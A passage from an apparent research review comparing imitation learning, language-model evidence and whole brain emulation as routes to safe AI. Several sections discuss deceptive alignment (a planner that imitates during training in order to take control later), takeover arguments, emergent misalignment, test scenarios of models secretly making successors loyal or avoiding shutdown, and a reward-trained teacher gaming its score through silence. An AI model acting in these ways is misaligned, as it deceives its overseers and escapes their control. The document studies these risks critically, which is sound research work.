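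A later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accused Yudkowsky of asserting the bold claim that GPTs are not imitators but defending a more modest one. In the comments, he defended the claim that being an actual human is not enough to solve a GPT's task. The reviewer accepted this but did not think it supported the bolder claim. That criticism seems right. The task allows inhuman thinking, but only studying a particular model can establish whether it thinks that way.

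Cohen and Hutter's premise is about behaviour, so it could hold even if Yudkowsky is right about how predictors think. A system that thinks differently from a person could still act like one. But the system's method matters in new situations. If it predicts the pharmacist by running something like her own reasoning, it will probably still resemble her in a job she has never had. We have much less reason to expect this if it uses a very different method that happens to give the same answers at the pharmacy counter.

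Steven Byrnes sides with Cohen and Hutter in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), although he is otherwise very pessimistic. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.) He expects systems that plan towards goals to be ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it. But he exempts imitators because the people they imitate are mostly not ruthless, and he says Yudkowsky's argument does not convince him.

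### A planner inside the predictor

Cohen and Hutter list six arguments that an imitator could cause extinction. One, which they trace to a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, starts from the fact that predicting well can require deciding what to think about. For example, a system predicting a chess player's next move does better if it concentrates on the promising moves. Some part of the system therefore has to direct its attention, with accurate prediction as the goal. Most goals are easier to reach with control of the world's resources, including enormous amounts of computing power. According to the argument, the part that directs attention would realise this and try to take control of those resources.

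Cohen and Hutter reply that controlling the world mainly helps with long-term goals, while each prediction is over almost at once. Their main answer concerns what this inner planner would take its choices to affect. Anything that pursues a goal needs some model of what its actions do, and they compare two:

- On the narrow model, the planner's choices affect only the calculation now under way, and nothing that happens afterwards matters.
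- On the wide model, its choices change the state of a physical computer on Earth, and through that computer they can affect everything else.

Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no visible effect on the outside world until it produces an answer. The narrow model is simpler, so a planner that prefers simple explanations would adopt it and then have no reason to try to influence the world. In principle, a calculation could affect the outside world by disturbing the hardware, but the planner would have to look for such an effect before it had ever seen one.

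Cohen and Hutter say that the wide model requires more than the knowledge of Earth that the system needs to predict people, even though Earth includes the computer it runs on. A planner has to compare the results of all the choices open to it, but even a complete description of Earth contains only the choices it does make. To work out what the others would lead to, the planner needs an additional rule that connects each possible choice to a change in one particular computer, and this rule makes the wide model more complex.

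The size of this difference in complexity is open to dispute. The additional rule might be short for a system that has read thousands of accounts of how computers and language models work. It is also uncertain how strongly large neural networks favour simple explanations of this kind. However, ordinary training gives the planner nothing to gain from the wide model, because the recorded text is fixed and no prediction changes what the system will have to predict next. If designers instead scored a system on its accuracy over long conversations with real people, it could improve its score by making those people more predictable, and the narrow model would no longer be good enough.

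In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth is less confident than Cohen and Hutter. He agrees that, because prediction is difficult, training could produce a goal-seeking process more intelligent than the demonstrator, though it is unclear whether that process would have any goal beyond accurate prediction. He suspects that imitation with very large networks is not safe by default. He also cites later work by Cohen and colleagues, on imitators that are then modified using reward, as more pessimistic about how imitators behave in new situations. But he thinks that a safe method of imitation exists, and that finding it is more like an ordinary machine learning problem than a philosophical puzzle.

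### A planner that only pretends to imitate

A system is *deceptively aligned* if it behaves as its designers want during training only because this helps it pursue some other goal later. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described the possibility in 2019, and Cohen and Hutter adapt it to imitators. Suppose two networks predict human actions equally well. One works out what a person would do and gives that as its answer. The other contains a planner with its own goal. The planner knows that it is running on a computer on Earth, that training will change it if its answers differ from a person's, and that its answers will have real effects after training. It therefore imitates people well during training to protect its goal, and takes control when it gets the chance.

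The two networks give the same answers throughout training, so they have the same loss. Cohen and Hutter point out that Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that something like this might happen, and gave examples involving reinforcement learning. Applying the idea to imitators takes a further argument, which Cohen and Hutter believe fails in two places.

The planner's beliefs are one weak point in this argument. People naturally think of the world as lasting, because they would soon die if they didn't. A planner that arises during training has to help with only one prediction at a time, and it can do that while treating each calculation as its whole world. To have a reason to protect its own parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network that make it what it is, it would also need some idea of what counts as "itself". Existing planning programs work well without one.

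The planner may also be unable to protect itself. Some part of the deceptive network must work out what a person would do, or the network couldn't imitate anyone. During training, the planner only approves that part's answer, over and over. Cohen and Hutter point out that this takes no intelligence. A fixed "yes" would work just as well, and the network could use the planner's parameters to improve its predictions instead. Training also keeps adjusting those parameters. The planner can't steer the adjustments because it has only one acceptable choice, so Cohen and Hutter expect it to degrade.

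The planner and the imitating part might share parameters, which would make it harder to remove one without damaging the other. Cohen and Hutter expect that the network would still lose an ability to scheme if it never used it. They compare this to a network trained both to say what is in a picture and to name the artist in an audio recording. If engineers stop training it on audio, its ability to recognise artists will fade as training adapts the shared parameters to pictures.

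They admit that this argument is not conclusive and depends on the network's design. The argument also has a gap, because training changes a parameter only if a small change in it would affect the loss. If the planner approves every answer very firmly, small changes to its parameters may not affect the network's output, and training might leave them almost untouched for a long time. However, many training methods also shrink parameters that aren't useful, which would make the planner less likely to survive. Whether it would disappear before the end of training is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between networks.

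Another reason for doubt is that some of the text the system copies describes people who act kindly and then betray each other. A developer who later rewards friendly behaviour can't easily separate sincere kindness from kindness that comes before a betrayal, because they look the same. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, observes that people who behave kindly in internet text usually don't turn on each other as soon as circumstances change. A system that copies such text should therefore mostly learn kindness that lasts.

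Cohen and Hutter reject four other arguments. The first is that outside intelligences might plant errors in the imitator's predictions by making themselves a plausible explanation of its data. The second is that pursuing a goal perfectly is a simpler idea than pursuing it as a human would, so the imitator might learn the simpler idea instead. The third is that the imitator might come to act out a story about an AI that takes over. The fourth is that a system able to simulate human planning must contain a planner that could act for itself.

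### What the argument would establish

Even if every step of the argument is sound, it shows only that a pure imitator would be very unlikely to take total control and then cause or allow extinction. It doesn't rule out most of the harm people do to each other. A perfect imitator of a con man would cheat its customers, and a perfect imitator of a tyrant might keep everyone alive and obedient. Cohen and Hutter's argument does make any takeover look unlikely, but only by relying on the premise that no one has ever managed one, and Barnett attributed that to a lack of ability.

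Cohen and Hutter regard long-term planning agents, which designers train to be as competent as possible, as the real threat, and they want regulators to restrict these agents. They worry that this effort will stall if the same rules also put heavy burdens on imitators. A regulator who followed this advice would have to define "pure imitator" and exclude today's leading chatbots from that category, because developers train them further by reward.

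Byrnes raises a more basic difficulty in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. He argues that pure imitation will never lead to superintelligence, because it can't go far beyond what people have already worked out. Developers who want more will have to add planning towards goals or switch to a different kind of AI, and either way they lose the safety that came from copying people. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented language, science and industry without outside help. Byrnes thinks language models could do the same only if some process kept selecting the new ideas that worked, and that over the centuries this process would replace most of what the models had learned from people.

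A commenter objected that this shows only that current models are poor imitators, since a perfect imitation of a person would also learn and invent as she does. Byrnes replied with the example of Joe, who spends a month studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. A language model can imitate Joe as he was before or after that month, but Byrnes doubts that such examples could teach it to learn a subject missing from its training data the way Joe would. If he is right, an imitator could pass for Joe for an afternoon but fall behind him over a year as he learned new things.

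To imitate people "well", an AI would therefore also have to imitate how they change. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* accepts this requirement and calls for a theory of how a network could learn to copy someone who is still learning. Wyeth hopes such an imitator could eventually run much faster than the person it copies, but he expects pure imitation to use computing power less efficiently than large models trained with reinforcement learning. If he is right, developers in a race would have a reason to choose those models, which Cohen and Hutter's argument does not cover.

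## What language models show about values learned from human text

Nobody has built a perfect imitator, but language models are the largest test of imitation so far. Developers make them in two stages. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built several small models from scratch. In the first stage, each model learned to predict about 550 billion tokens of text, where a token is a word or part of one. In the second, it learned to imitate 2.15 million example conversations, and then to favour the better answer in each of 270,000 pairs. The training on conversations covered about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of the amount in the first stage. Commercial developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which people or programs score the model's own answers.

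A language model trained to predict text learns to imitate everyone whose writing is in the data. When it is trained on example conversations, it imitates a much narrower source, since each conversation shows how a good assistant would reply. Training with reward differs from both because the model isn't imitating anyone.

### Predicting what people will choose

The prediction test measures only whether a system knows what people value or would do. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to build one model to predict people's choices in any psychology experiment that researchers can describe in words. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on records of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

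Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing. In the preprint, Centaur's average loss on those people's choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. This means Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, and the specialised models about 57%. Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments that were not in its training data, including a set of logic problems.

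Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was partly relying on shortcuts. They chose four tasks on which it had done especially well and deleted the instructions, leaving only a record of what happened. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. It also beat them when Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, which a system that followed instructions would have obeyed. On two tasks, it beat them even when it saw only the person's earlier key presses.

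Habits such as alternating between two keys are real human behaviour, so it is reasonable for a predictor to use them, but they reveal little about how someone would act in a different kind of task. Centaur did predict best with the full instructions, so it used them to some extent. An outside researcher told Live Science (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*) that four tasks could not refute the whole programme but did shift the burden of proof.

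*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predict the spread of answers within a group, rather than one person's answer, on questions from 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas. A score of 0 means doing no better than assuming that every answer is equally popular, and 100 means a perfect match. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Newer models would probably do better, since scores rose steadily with model size. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where most people agree but worsened them where people are divided, and this may hold for newer models too. An assistant trained this way may know the majority's values well but underestimate how many people disagree.

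### Predicting one particular person

A *digital twin* is a simulation of one individual, usually a language model that has read a lot about that person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. The early version of the study reported that the twins matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. A later revision uses Claude Opus 5.5 and gives these results for the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family:

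| Source of the predicted answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Twin given only age, sex and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always giving the most common answer is the important baseline, because a program can do it without knowing anything about the person. The best twins closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

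Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much weaker results with new questions. They gave each twin one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then compared the twins' answers with those of the same people in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' average accuracy was 0.748. A model given only demographic facts scored 0.746, and one given no information about the person scored 0.734. Within each outcome, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged about 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

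The twins' errors were also systematic. The twins reproduced some opinions of the people they were meant to copy, but their answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of their originals. Their answers showed more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than their originals' answers did.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, worked out how much of a person the twins miss. In symbols, they split person $p$'s answer to question $i$ into four parts:

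$$y_{pi} = m_i + s_p + s_{pi} + e_{pi}$$

Here $m_i$ is the average answer to the question, and $s_p$ is the person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others. The term $s_{pi}$ is her lasting view on that particular question, and $e_{pi}$ is noise that varies between occasions. A pharmacist might share most of her colleagues' opinions but object strongly to selling homeopathic remedies, and that objection would be in $s_{pi}$.

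In a survey that asked people the same questions twice, $s_{pi}$ made up 54.8% of the variation around the average answers, $s_p$ made up 6.4%, and the rest was noise. The twins recovered about a tenth of $s_{pi}$, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%, so much of what the twins missed was predictable. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues studied, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the twins. Training one model on human answers raised the spread of its answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, so they looked more like those of a real crowd, but the model got worse at predicting which person held which view.

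These findings conflict less with Park's than they seem to. Park's interviews covered people's lives and their views on society. In them, participants directly answered about one survey question in ten and said enough to infer their answers to another four in ten. Ahn and colleagues also found that the twins did far better on questions about support for policies, where they recovered roughly a quarter of $s_{pi}$, than on other questions, where they recovered less than 1%. A language model can apparently infer many of a person's political and moral opinions from what she has said about related matters, but it can't infer opinions that nothing in the record points to.

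Behaviour was harder to predict than opinions. Park's participants also played five economic games for real money, choosing, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed twins were off by 0.29 on average, no better than predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28) or using demographic facts alone (0.27). Participants differed from their own earlier choices by only 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. If so, a system could describe someone's beliefs well and still be a poor substitute for her in decisions where she has something to gain.

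### Where an assistant's character comes from

A base model can write as a nurse or as a swindler, since both appear in its training text, so something has to determine which one answers the user. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, talking to a chatbot is roughly like talking to a character in a story that the model is writing. This would explain some human-like behaviour that developers never asked for. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* gives the example of Claude promising to bring staff their snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

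If the Assistant is a character from the training text, then stories and articles about AI should affect how it behaves. Tice and colleagues tested this by training four versions of a model that differed only in the material about AI. They then gave each version thousands of scenarios with two options. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The bad option always offered something useful for many goals, such as more resources or avoiding a shutdown. For most of the questions, Tice and colleagues had also generated documents about AI systems in similar situations, but they held back a separate set that had no matching documents. The versions chose the bad option this often:

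| Change to the training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the text. Most of the benefit remained when the good documents were added only during the last tenth of training. The benefit also survived the second stage, identical training on conversations and preferences. After that stage, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with good documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unchanged version. The version trained on the bad documents also behaved better than the unchanged one after the same further training, perhaps because bad behaviour is easier to train away once a model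 represents it clearly.

These were multiple-choice questions, so a model gave up nothing by picking the good option. The scenarios describe the kind of power that the power test is about, but the models never had that power. The result also complicates the idea that language models get their values by copying people, because other language models wrote the helpful documents, which described how AI systems behave. A model's conduct may therefore depend more on how its training text describes AI systems than on how people treat each other.

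Small amounts of bad training can change this character a great deal. In *emergent misalignment*, training on bad examples in one narrow area makes a model behave badly in many others. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write computer code with security holes. The models then gave toxic and harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The harmful and educational examples contained the same kind of flaws, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. The persona account offers a plausible explanation. Someone who quietly gives a customer unsafe code is probably dishonest in other ways too, but showing students the same code in a lesson doesn't suggest dishonesty.

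Misbehaviour learned from narrow training can spread to a large share of a model's answers. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested the persona account more directly. The experimenters identified a pattern in a model's internal activity that seemed to correspond to a bad character. Blocking it throughout the narrow training reduced broad misbehaviour from 27.7% of answers to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size made almost no difference. Adding the first pattern to the original model made it misbehave without any further training. Narrow training therefore seems to have strengthened a character that the model could already play.

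But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reasons narrow training can cause broad misalignment as still contested. It also warns that many tests measure a model's behavior only after the narrow training, so they can't separate new faults from ones the model already had.

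Language models behave well enough in everyday situations to count as evidence for imitation learning. Byrnes, who is no optimist, grants in *Foom & Doom 2* that Claude's generally nice behaviour is some reason to feel good about current models. But in some models, at least, good conduct is much less stable than it is in a conscientious pharmacist, who would not start lying to her friends because her employer had her copy out some bad invoices.

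### Getting past human skill

If developers wanted only a system that behaves like a decent person, they might stop after the imitation stage. But they also want systems that can solve problems no person has solved, and imitation doesn't directly train for that. For example, training a model to predict a mathematician's next line doesn't reward it for writing a better one.

Christiano's early answer was to imitate people who have help. Suppose engineers train an imitator on a careful researcher working alone. They then give her ten copies of it. When a hard question comes in, she splits it up, hands the parts to the copies and combines their answers. The engineers train a new imitator on the work of this whole team, replace her ten helpers with copies of the new one and repeat the process:

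$$A_{n+1} = \text{imitation of (the researcher with ten copies of } A_n)$$

If each imitation were perfect, $A_1$ would do the work of 11 people, $A_2$ that of 111 and $A_3$ that of 1,111. Each system only imitates, so nobody has to write down a goal. At every level, the researcher decides how to divide the question and what to do with the answers.

The scheme depends on whether hard problems can be divided this way, and some discoveries may require one worker to keep the whole problem in mind for months. If each simulated worker makes one serious mistake per thousand questions, a team of 1,111 will average about one mistake per problem, and the next imitator may learn to reproduce it. Even without mistakes, well-meaning workers who each see only part of the problem could together produce something that none of them would have approved.

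In practice, developers use reinforcement learning to train models beyond the limit of human skill. A program can run code to see if it works, or check a proof line by line, even if no human could have written either. Training then favours whatever succeeded. But the designers must again express what they want as a score, which brings back the problems of reward hacking.

### Why staying close to an imitator is not enough

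Developers hope that the penalty for straying from the base model will keep some of the safety of imitation. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the system takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and the base model gives it probability $\beta(a)$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

The penalty is measured in nats. If the system always does something that the base model would do one time in 1,000, the penalty is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the base model would never do it, the penalty is infinite. This looks like a strong safeguard, because a harmful act that is impossible for the base model stays impossible for the system.

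The weakness is that the base model only approximates people. Suppose a pharmacist would never fill a forged prescription, but her imitator, which was trained on few examples of forgeries, gives filling one a probability of 1 in 1,000. For that forgery, a reward-trained system that always fills them has an infinite KL divergence from the pharmacist but only 6.9 nats from her imitator. Later forgeries may add even less, because the imitator predicts from everything that has happened so far, and after a few filled forgeries it may predict that this pharmacist will fill the next one. If it gives that a probability of 0.95, each further forgery adds about 0.05 nats.

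Cohen and colleagues proved in 2025 that an ideal imitator would have this problem however much data it had. Their imitator considers every program that could describe the demonstrator and gives more weight to shorter ones. Each program has a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues reward. If the switch takes $\Delta$ extra bits to describe, the variant has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original program's weight. Past data can't reduce this ratio, since both have made the same predictions so far. When the event occurs, a reward-seeking system can therefore start acting like the variant for a one-time penalty of about $\Delta$ bits, however long it continues. If $\Delta$ were 20, the penalty would be about 14 nats.

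More data can rule out an event as a trigger only after that event has happened, and some events always remain that have not happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning to play a teacher, while the base model played the student. The teacher received a higher reward when another program rated the student's replies as more positive. They limited the teacher's total departure from the base model to either 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

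The teacher learned to say nothing because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward, and silence left room for many more replies. With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early in the conversation to establish the pattern, after which the base model predicted more silence. With 10 nats, it did the same less reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the untrained base model's over the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time.

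A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that has about a one in 22,000 chance under the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the system probably diverged more from people than from the base model that imitates them. Longer conversations lowered the average divergence per token, but the teacher with a 10-nat budget was silent about as often, and the one with a 20-nat budget was silent more often.

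The experiment shows that a reward-trained system can exploit its imitator's uncertainty, even under a fairly tight limit. However, a silent teacher is far from a disaster, and Mixtral is weak by current standards. The experiment also leaves one step of the theory untested. According to the theory, strategies for getting nearly the maximum reward are simple to describe *because* they get it, but silence would be a simple strategy under any reward.

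The proposed remedy is to measure the reward-trained system's distance from the conservative imitator described earlier. As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among the imitator's plausible models, the imitator never makes an action more likely than she would. This also keeps the reward-trained system from doing anything she would never do. But nobody knows how to build a practical version for large language models. Cohen and colleagues also admit that the remedy could limit how far a system exceeds human ability, even though exceeding it is the reason for adding reward.

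### Whether human-like motives survive reward

Byrnes thinks today's language models behave well mainly because they imitate people, and he expects this protection to weaken as reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training. A model trained by imitation picks up people's habits, but reinforcement learning preserves those habits only if they don't lower the model's score. Suppose a model trained on a pharmacist's records takes over her queue, and its developers reward it for the number of customers served. She used to phone a doctor whenever a dose looked odd. Those calls take time, so training gradually makes them rarer, though nobody decided to remove them. The model would keep most of her habits after a little reward training, but after a lot it would keep only those that didn't reduce the number of customers it served.

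The best reply is that reinforcement learning starts from a human-like character and mostly builds on what that character already does. A kind person can become a far better engineer without becoming ruthless, and a model might do the same. Tice and colleagues found that tendencies learned from text prediction survived later training, which gives this some support. So does the observation that prompted *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*. The interviewer noticed that Anthropic's coding agent had become very capable while remaining friendly and willing to accept correction.

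Emergent misalignment can support either side. If narrow training can shift a model's whole character, then rewarding a model for honest work might make it more honest in general, and rewarding it for cheating on coding tests might make it more dishonest in general. On this view, what developers reward matters at least as much as how much reward training they do.

The reply fits current models better than Byrnes's prediction does, but his prediction is about models trained with much more reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning in their second stage, which was tiny compared with the first. A better test would start from one base model, increase the amount of reinforcement learning in steps, and check after each step whether the model kept human habits that lowered its reward.

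Even a good result would not answer Byrnes's main concern. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he worries most about a different kind of AI, which he expects to come after language models. It would learn from reward and plan ahead, somewhat as a brain does, without ever having been trained to imitate people, so it would have no human-like character to preserve.

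## What whole brain emulation would require

The builders of an emulation would copy a brain that already has a human character, so the emulation would not have to learn one from text or keep it through reward training. They would have to preserve that brain, image it, trace its wiring, work out how each neuron and synapse behaves, run the resulting model, give it a body and surroundings, and check it against the person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) finds that methods for recording, mapping and modelling brains have all improved greatly since Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. But nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and the answer affects the cost of every step.

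### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom sorted possible brain models into levels of detail. The highest level represents whole brain regions and what each of them does. Lower levels represent, in turn, individual neurons and their spikes (the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal to each other), the voltages and ion channels in each part of a cell, the cell's proteins, and finally single molecules. A high-level model needs little computing power, but its builders must already understand what each region does. Lower-level models require much less of this understanding but far more data and computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain ranged from $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ operations per second, depending on the level. The experts at their 2007 workshop leaned towards modelling the detailed electrical behaviour of individual cells.

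Costs rise quickly even among the models that neuroscientists use every day:

| Neuron model | What it represents | Operations per neuron per millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | One voltage that builds up, leaks away and resets after each spike | 4–40 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | The voltage, and the channels that let sodium and potassium through the cell membrane | A few hundred to over 1,000 |
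| Five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley | The same for five connected parts of the cell | About 3,450 |

The simplest model leaves out some things real neurons do, such as firing in bursts. The one that needs the most computation can represent processing that seems to happen in a neuron's branches before it fires. Simulating every atom is not feasible even for a single neuron. Such simulations usually cover a few billionths of a second at most, while many of the processes that matter take milliseconds or longer.

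*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), sets a minimum standard for calling a model a brain emulation. The model must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, distinguish different types of cell and run in time steps short enough to represent single spikes. Simple neuron models are sufficient. The standard does not require plasticity, so a model could apparently meet it without being able to learn.

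### Preserving and imaging the brain

No existing method can scan a living brain in enough detail. Medical scanners can't pick out single neurons, and the structures that matter are much smaller. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals to other cells, are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Neuroscientists therefore want each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, to be 10 to 20 nanometres wide.

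Imaging at that resolution destroys the brain. Technicians pump chemicals through it at the time of death to preserve its structure, then remove it and cut it up. The emulation's builders could not later recover anything they had failed to record.

Electron microscopes have more than enough resolution. In one common method, a machine cuts the tissue into slices 30 to 100 nanometres thick and the microscope images them one by one. The fastest models use 91 beams at once and manage 100 to 200 million voxels per second, allowing for stops. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains $5\times10^{17}$ voxels at 10 nanometres, so at the higher rate a single microscope would need

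$$\frac{5\times10^{17}}{2\times10^{8}} = 2.5\times10^{9}\ \text{seconds} \approx 80\ \text{years}$$

Twenty microscopes could scan half a cubic centimetre of brain tissue in about four years. At that rate, a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres, which is 2,400 times larger, would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

That last figure appears in a 2026 forum memo on whether emulation could help with AI safety. The memo relies heavily on Zanichelli and colleagues' report, and the AI model Claude wrote most of the memo's appendices. The memo describes the four-year mouse scan as completed, but the report only projects it, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain this way. The total also depends heavily on resolution. Using 15-nanometre voxels would cut their number by a factor of 3.4 and shorten the human scan to about 57,000 microscope-years.

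Money is as much of a problem as time. *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons's companion essay to the report, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million. Multiplying that by 2,400 gives $480–720 billion for a human brain. Schons thinks newer methods could cut the cost of the first complete human wiring map to about $100 billion.

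Expansion microscopy is the most promising of these methods. Ordinary light microscopes can't resolve anything much smaller than 250 nanometres, so researchers enlarge the tissue. They soak it in a gel that swells in water and pulls everything apart evenly, to 16 or more times its original width. In 2025, a version called LICONN resolved details about 20 nanometres across and 50 nanometres deep. It took 6.5 hours to image 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain on a standard microscope. At that rate, one microscope would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year and take about 900,000 years to image a human brain.

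That is almost five times worse than electron microscopy, but the microscopes are much cheaper and LICONN's was not built for speed. According to the memo, existing light microscopes that image 56 times faster would cut the total to about 16,000 microscope-years if combined with LICONN's tissue preparation. So far, though, their resolution is too coarse for tracing neurons, and nobody has shown that the combination works.

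Expansion microscopy can also show where particular proteins are, which may be its more important advantage. Researchers do this by attaching fluorescent labels to the proteins in expanded tissue. Electron microscope images show the shapes of cells in shades of grey, with little sign of which receptors or ion channels the cells contain.

At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a human brain contains $1.2\times10^{21}$ voxels. Storing the images at one or two bytes per voxel would also take 1.2 to 2.4 zettabytes, roughly a tenth of the world's digital storage capacity in 2025. Good compression can already shrink such images 128-fold without harming the later steps, which makes storage less of an obstacle.

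### Tracing the wiring

The images don't show which fibre belongs to which neuron. Software has to follow each fibre from one image to the next, and an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart. Sometimes the software mistakenly records one neuron as several, or two neurons as one. People look for these errors and correct them, which is called proofreading.

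Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreading just the nearby branches of one large mouse neuron takes about 40 hours. That costs $400 at $10 an hour, though commercial services may charge $500 to $1,000. At $400 each, proofreading all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $34 trillion. This is surely an overestimate, because this type of neuron is one of the hardest to trace. The Wellcome Trust's estimate for a mouse is $7–21 billion, or $100–300 for each of its 70 million neurons.

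Software is reducing these costs quickly. Google's PATHFINDER system tries many ways of joining fragments, then scores each result by whether it has the shape of a real neuron. On high-quality images, it let people proofread 84 times as much tissue in the same time. If it did as well everywhere, the 40 hours would shrink to about half an hour and the $34 trillion to about $400 billion. Schons calculates that the whole process, including imaging, would have to cost one cent per neuron for a human wiring map to cost around $1 billion.

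A different approach makes the neurons easier to tell apart. Researchers use viruses to deliver genes that make each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which serves as a barcode. Software could then match two pieces of the same neuron even if the tissue between them was lost. But the best viruses injected into the bloodstream reach only 5–20% of the cells in a brain. The neurons also have to be alive to make the proteins, so anyone planning to be emulated would need the treatment beforehand.

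According to Schons, many experts expect software to take over nearly all proofreading soon. That seems likely, since proofreading is done entirely on computers and AI has been improving fast.

### Why a wiring map is not enough

A complete map would show which neurons connect to which, but not what each one does with the signals it receives. Two neurons of the same shape may contain different ion channels and so respond differently to the same input. The effect of a synapse depends on the chemical it releases and the receptors on the receiving neuron. Some of these properties can be inferred from structure. For example, Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that combined electrical recordings with electron microscopy and found that, in one part of the mouse cortex, larger synapses are reliably stronger.

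Modellers usually find the missing values by recording real neurons, then adjusting the model until its neurons behave the same way. These recordings have to come from a living brain, and no method can yet capture every neuron, even in a worm that has about 300. For large brains, physical limits will probably prevent complete recordings for the foreseeable future.

Even complete recordings of a brain's activity might not show which settings a model of it should have, because very different settings can produce the same activity, just as very different values can explain the same behaviour. Neuroscientists can partly get around this by genetically modifying neurons so that light switches them on or off, then observing how the neighbouring cells respond. This works in mice and flies, but nobody could do it throughout a human brain.

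Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning the rules in small animals. Researchers would measure both structure and activity in the same individuals, train a model to predict activity from structure, and apply it to brains they can only scan. In a human emulation, the wiring and protein labels would come from the person, while the rules for predicting activity from them would come from other brains, many of them not human. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic rather than copies of one person, because their builders will have to pool data from many individuals.

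It is also uncertain how much of a person a scan would capture. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on emulation, supports a campaign offering $100,000 to the first team to decode a non-trivial memory from a static record of a brain, such as a wiring map. Emulation doesn't strictly require decoding, since an emulation could use memories that its builders can't read. But decoding one would be good evidence that scans can capture memories.

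### How a brain changes over hours and days

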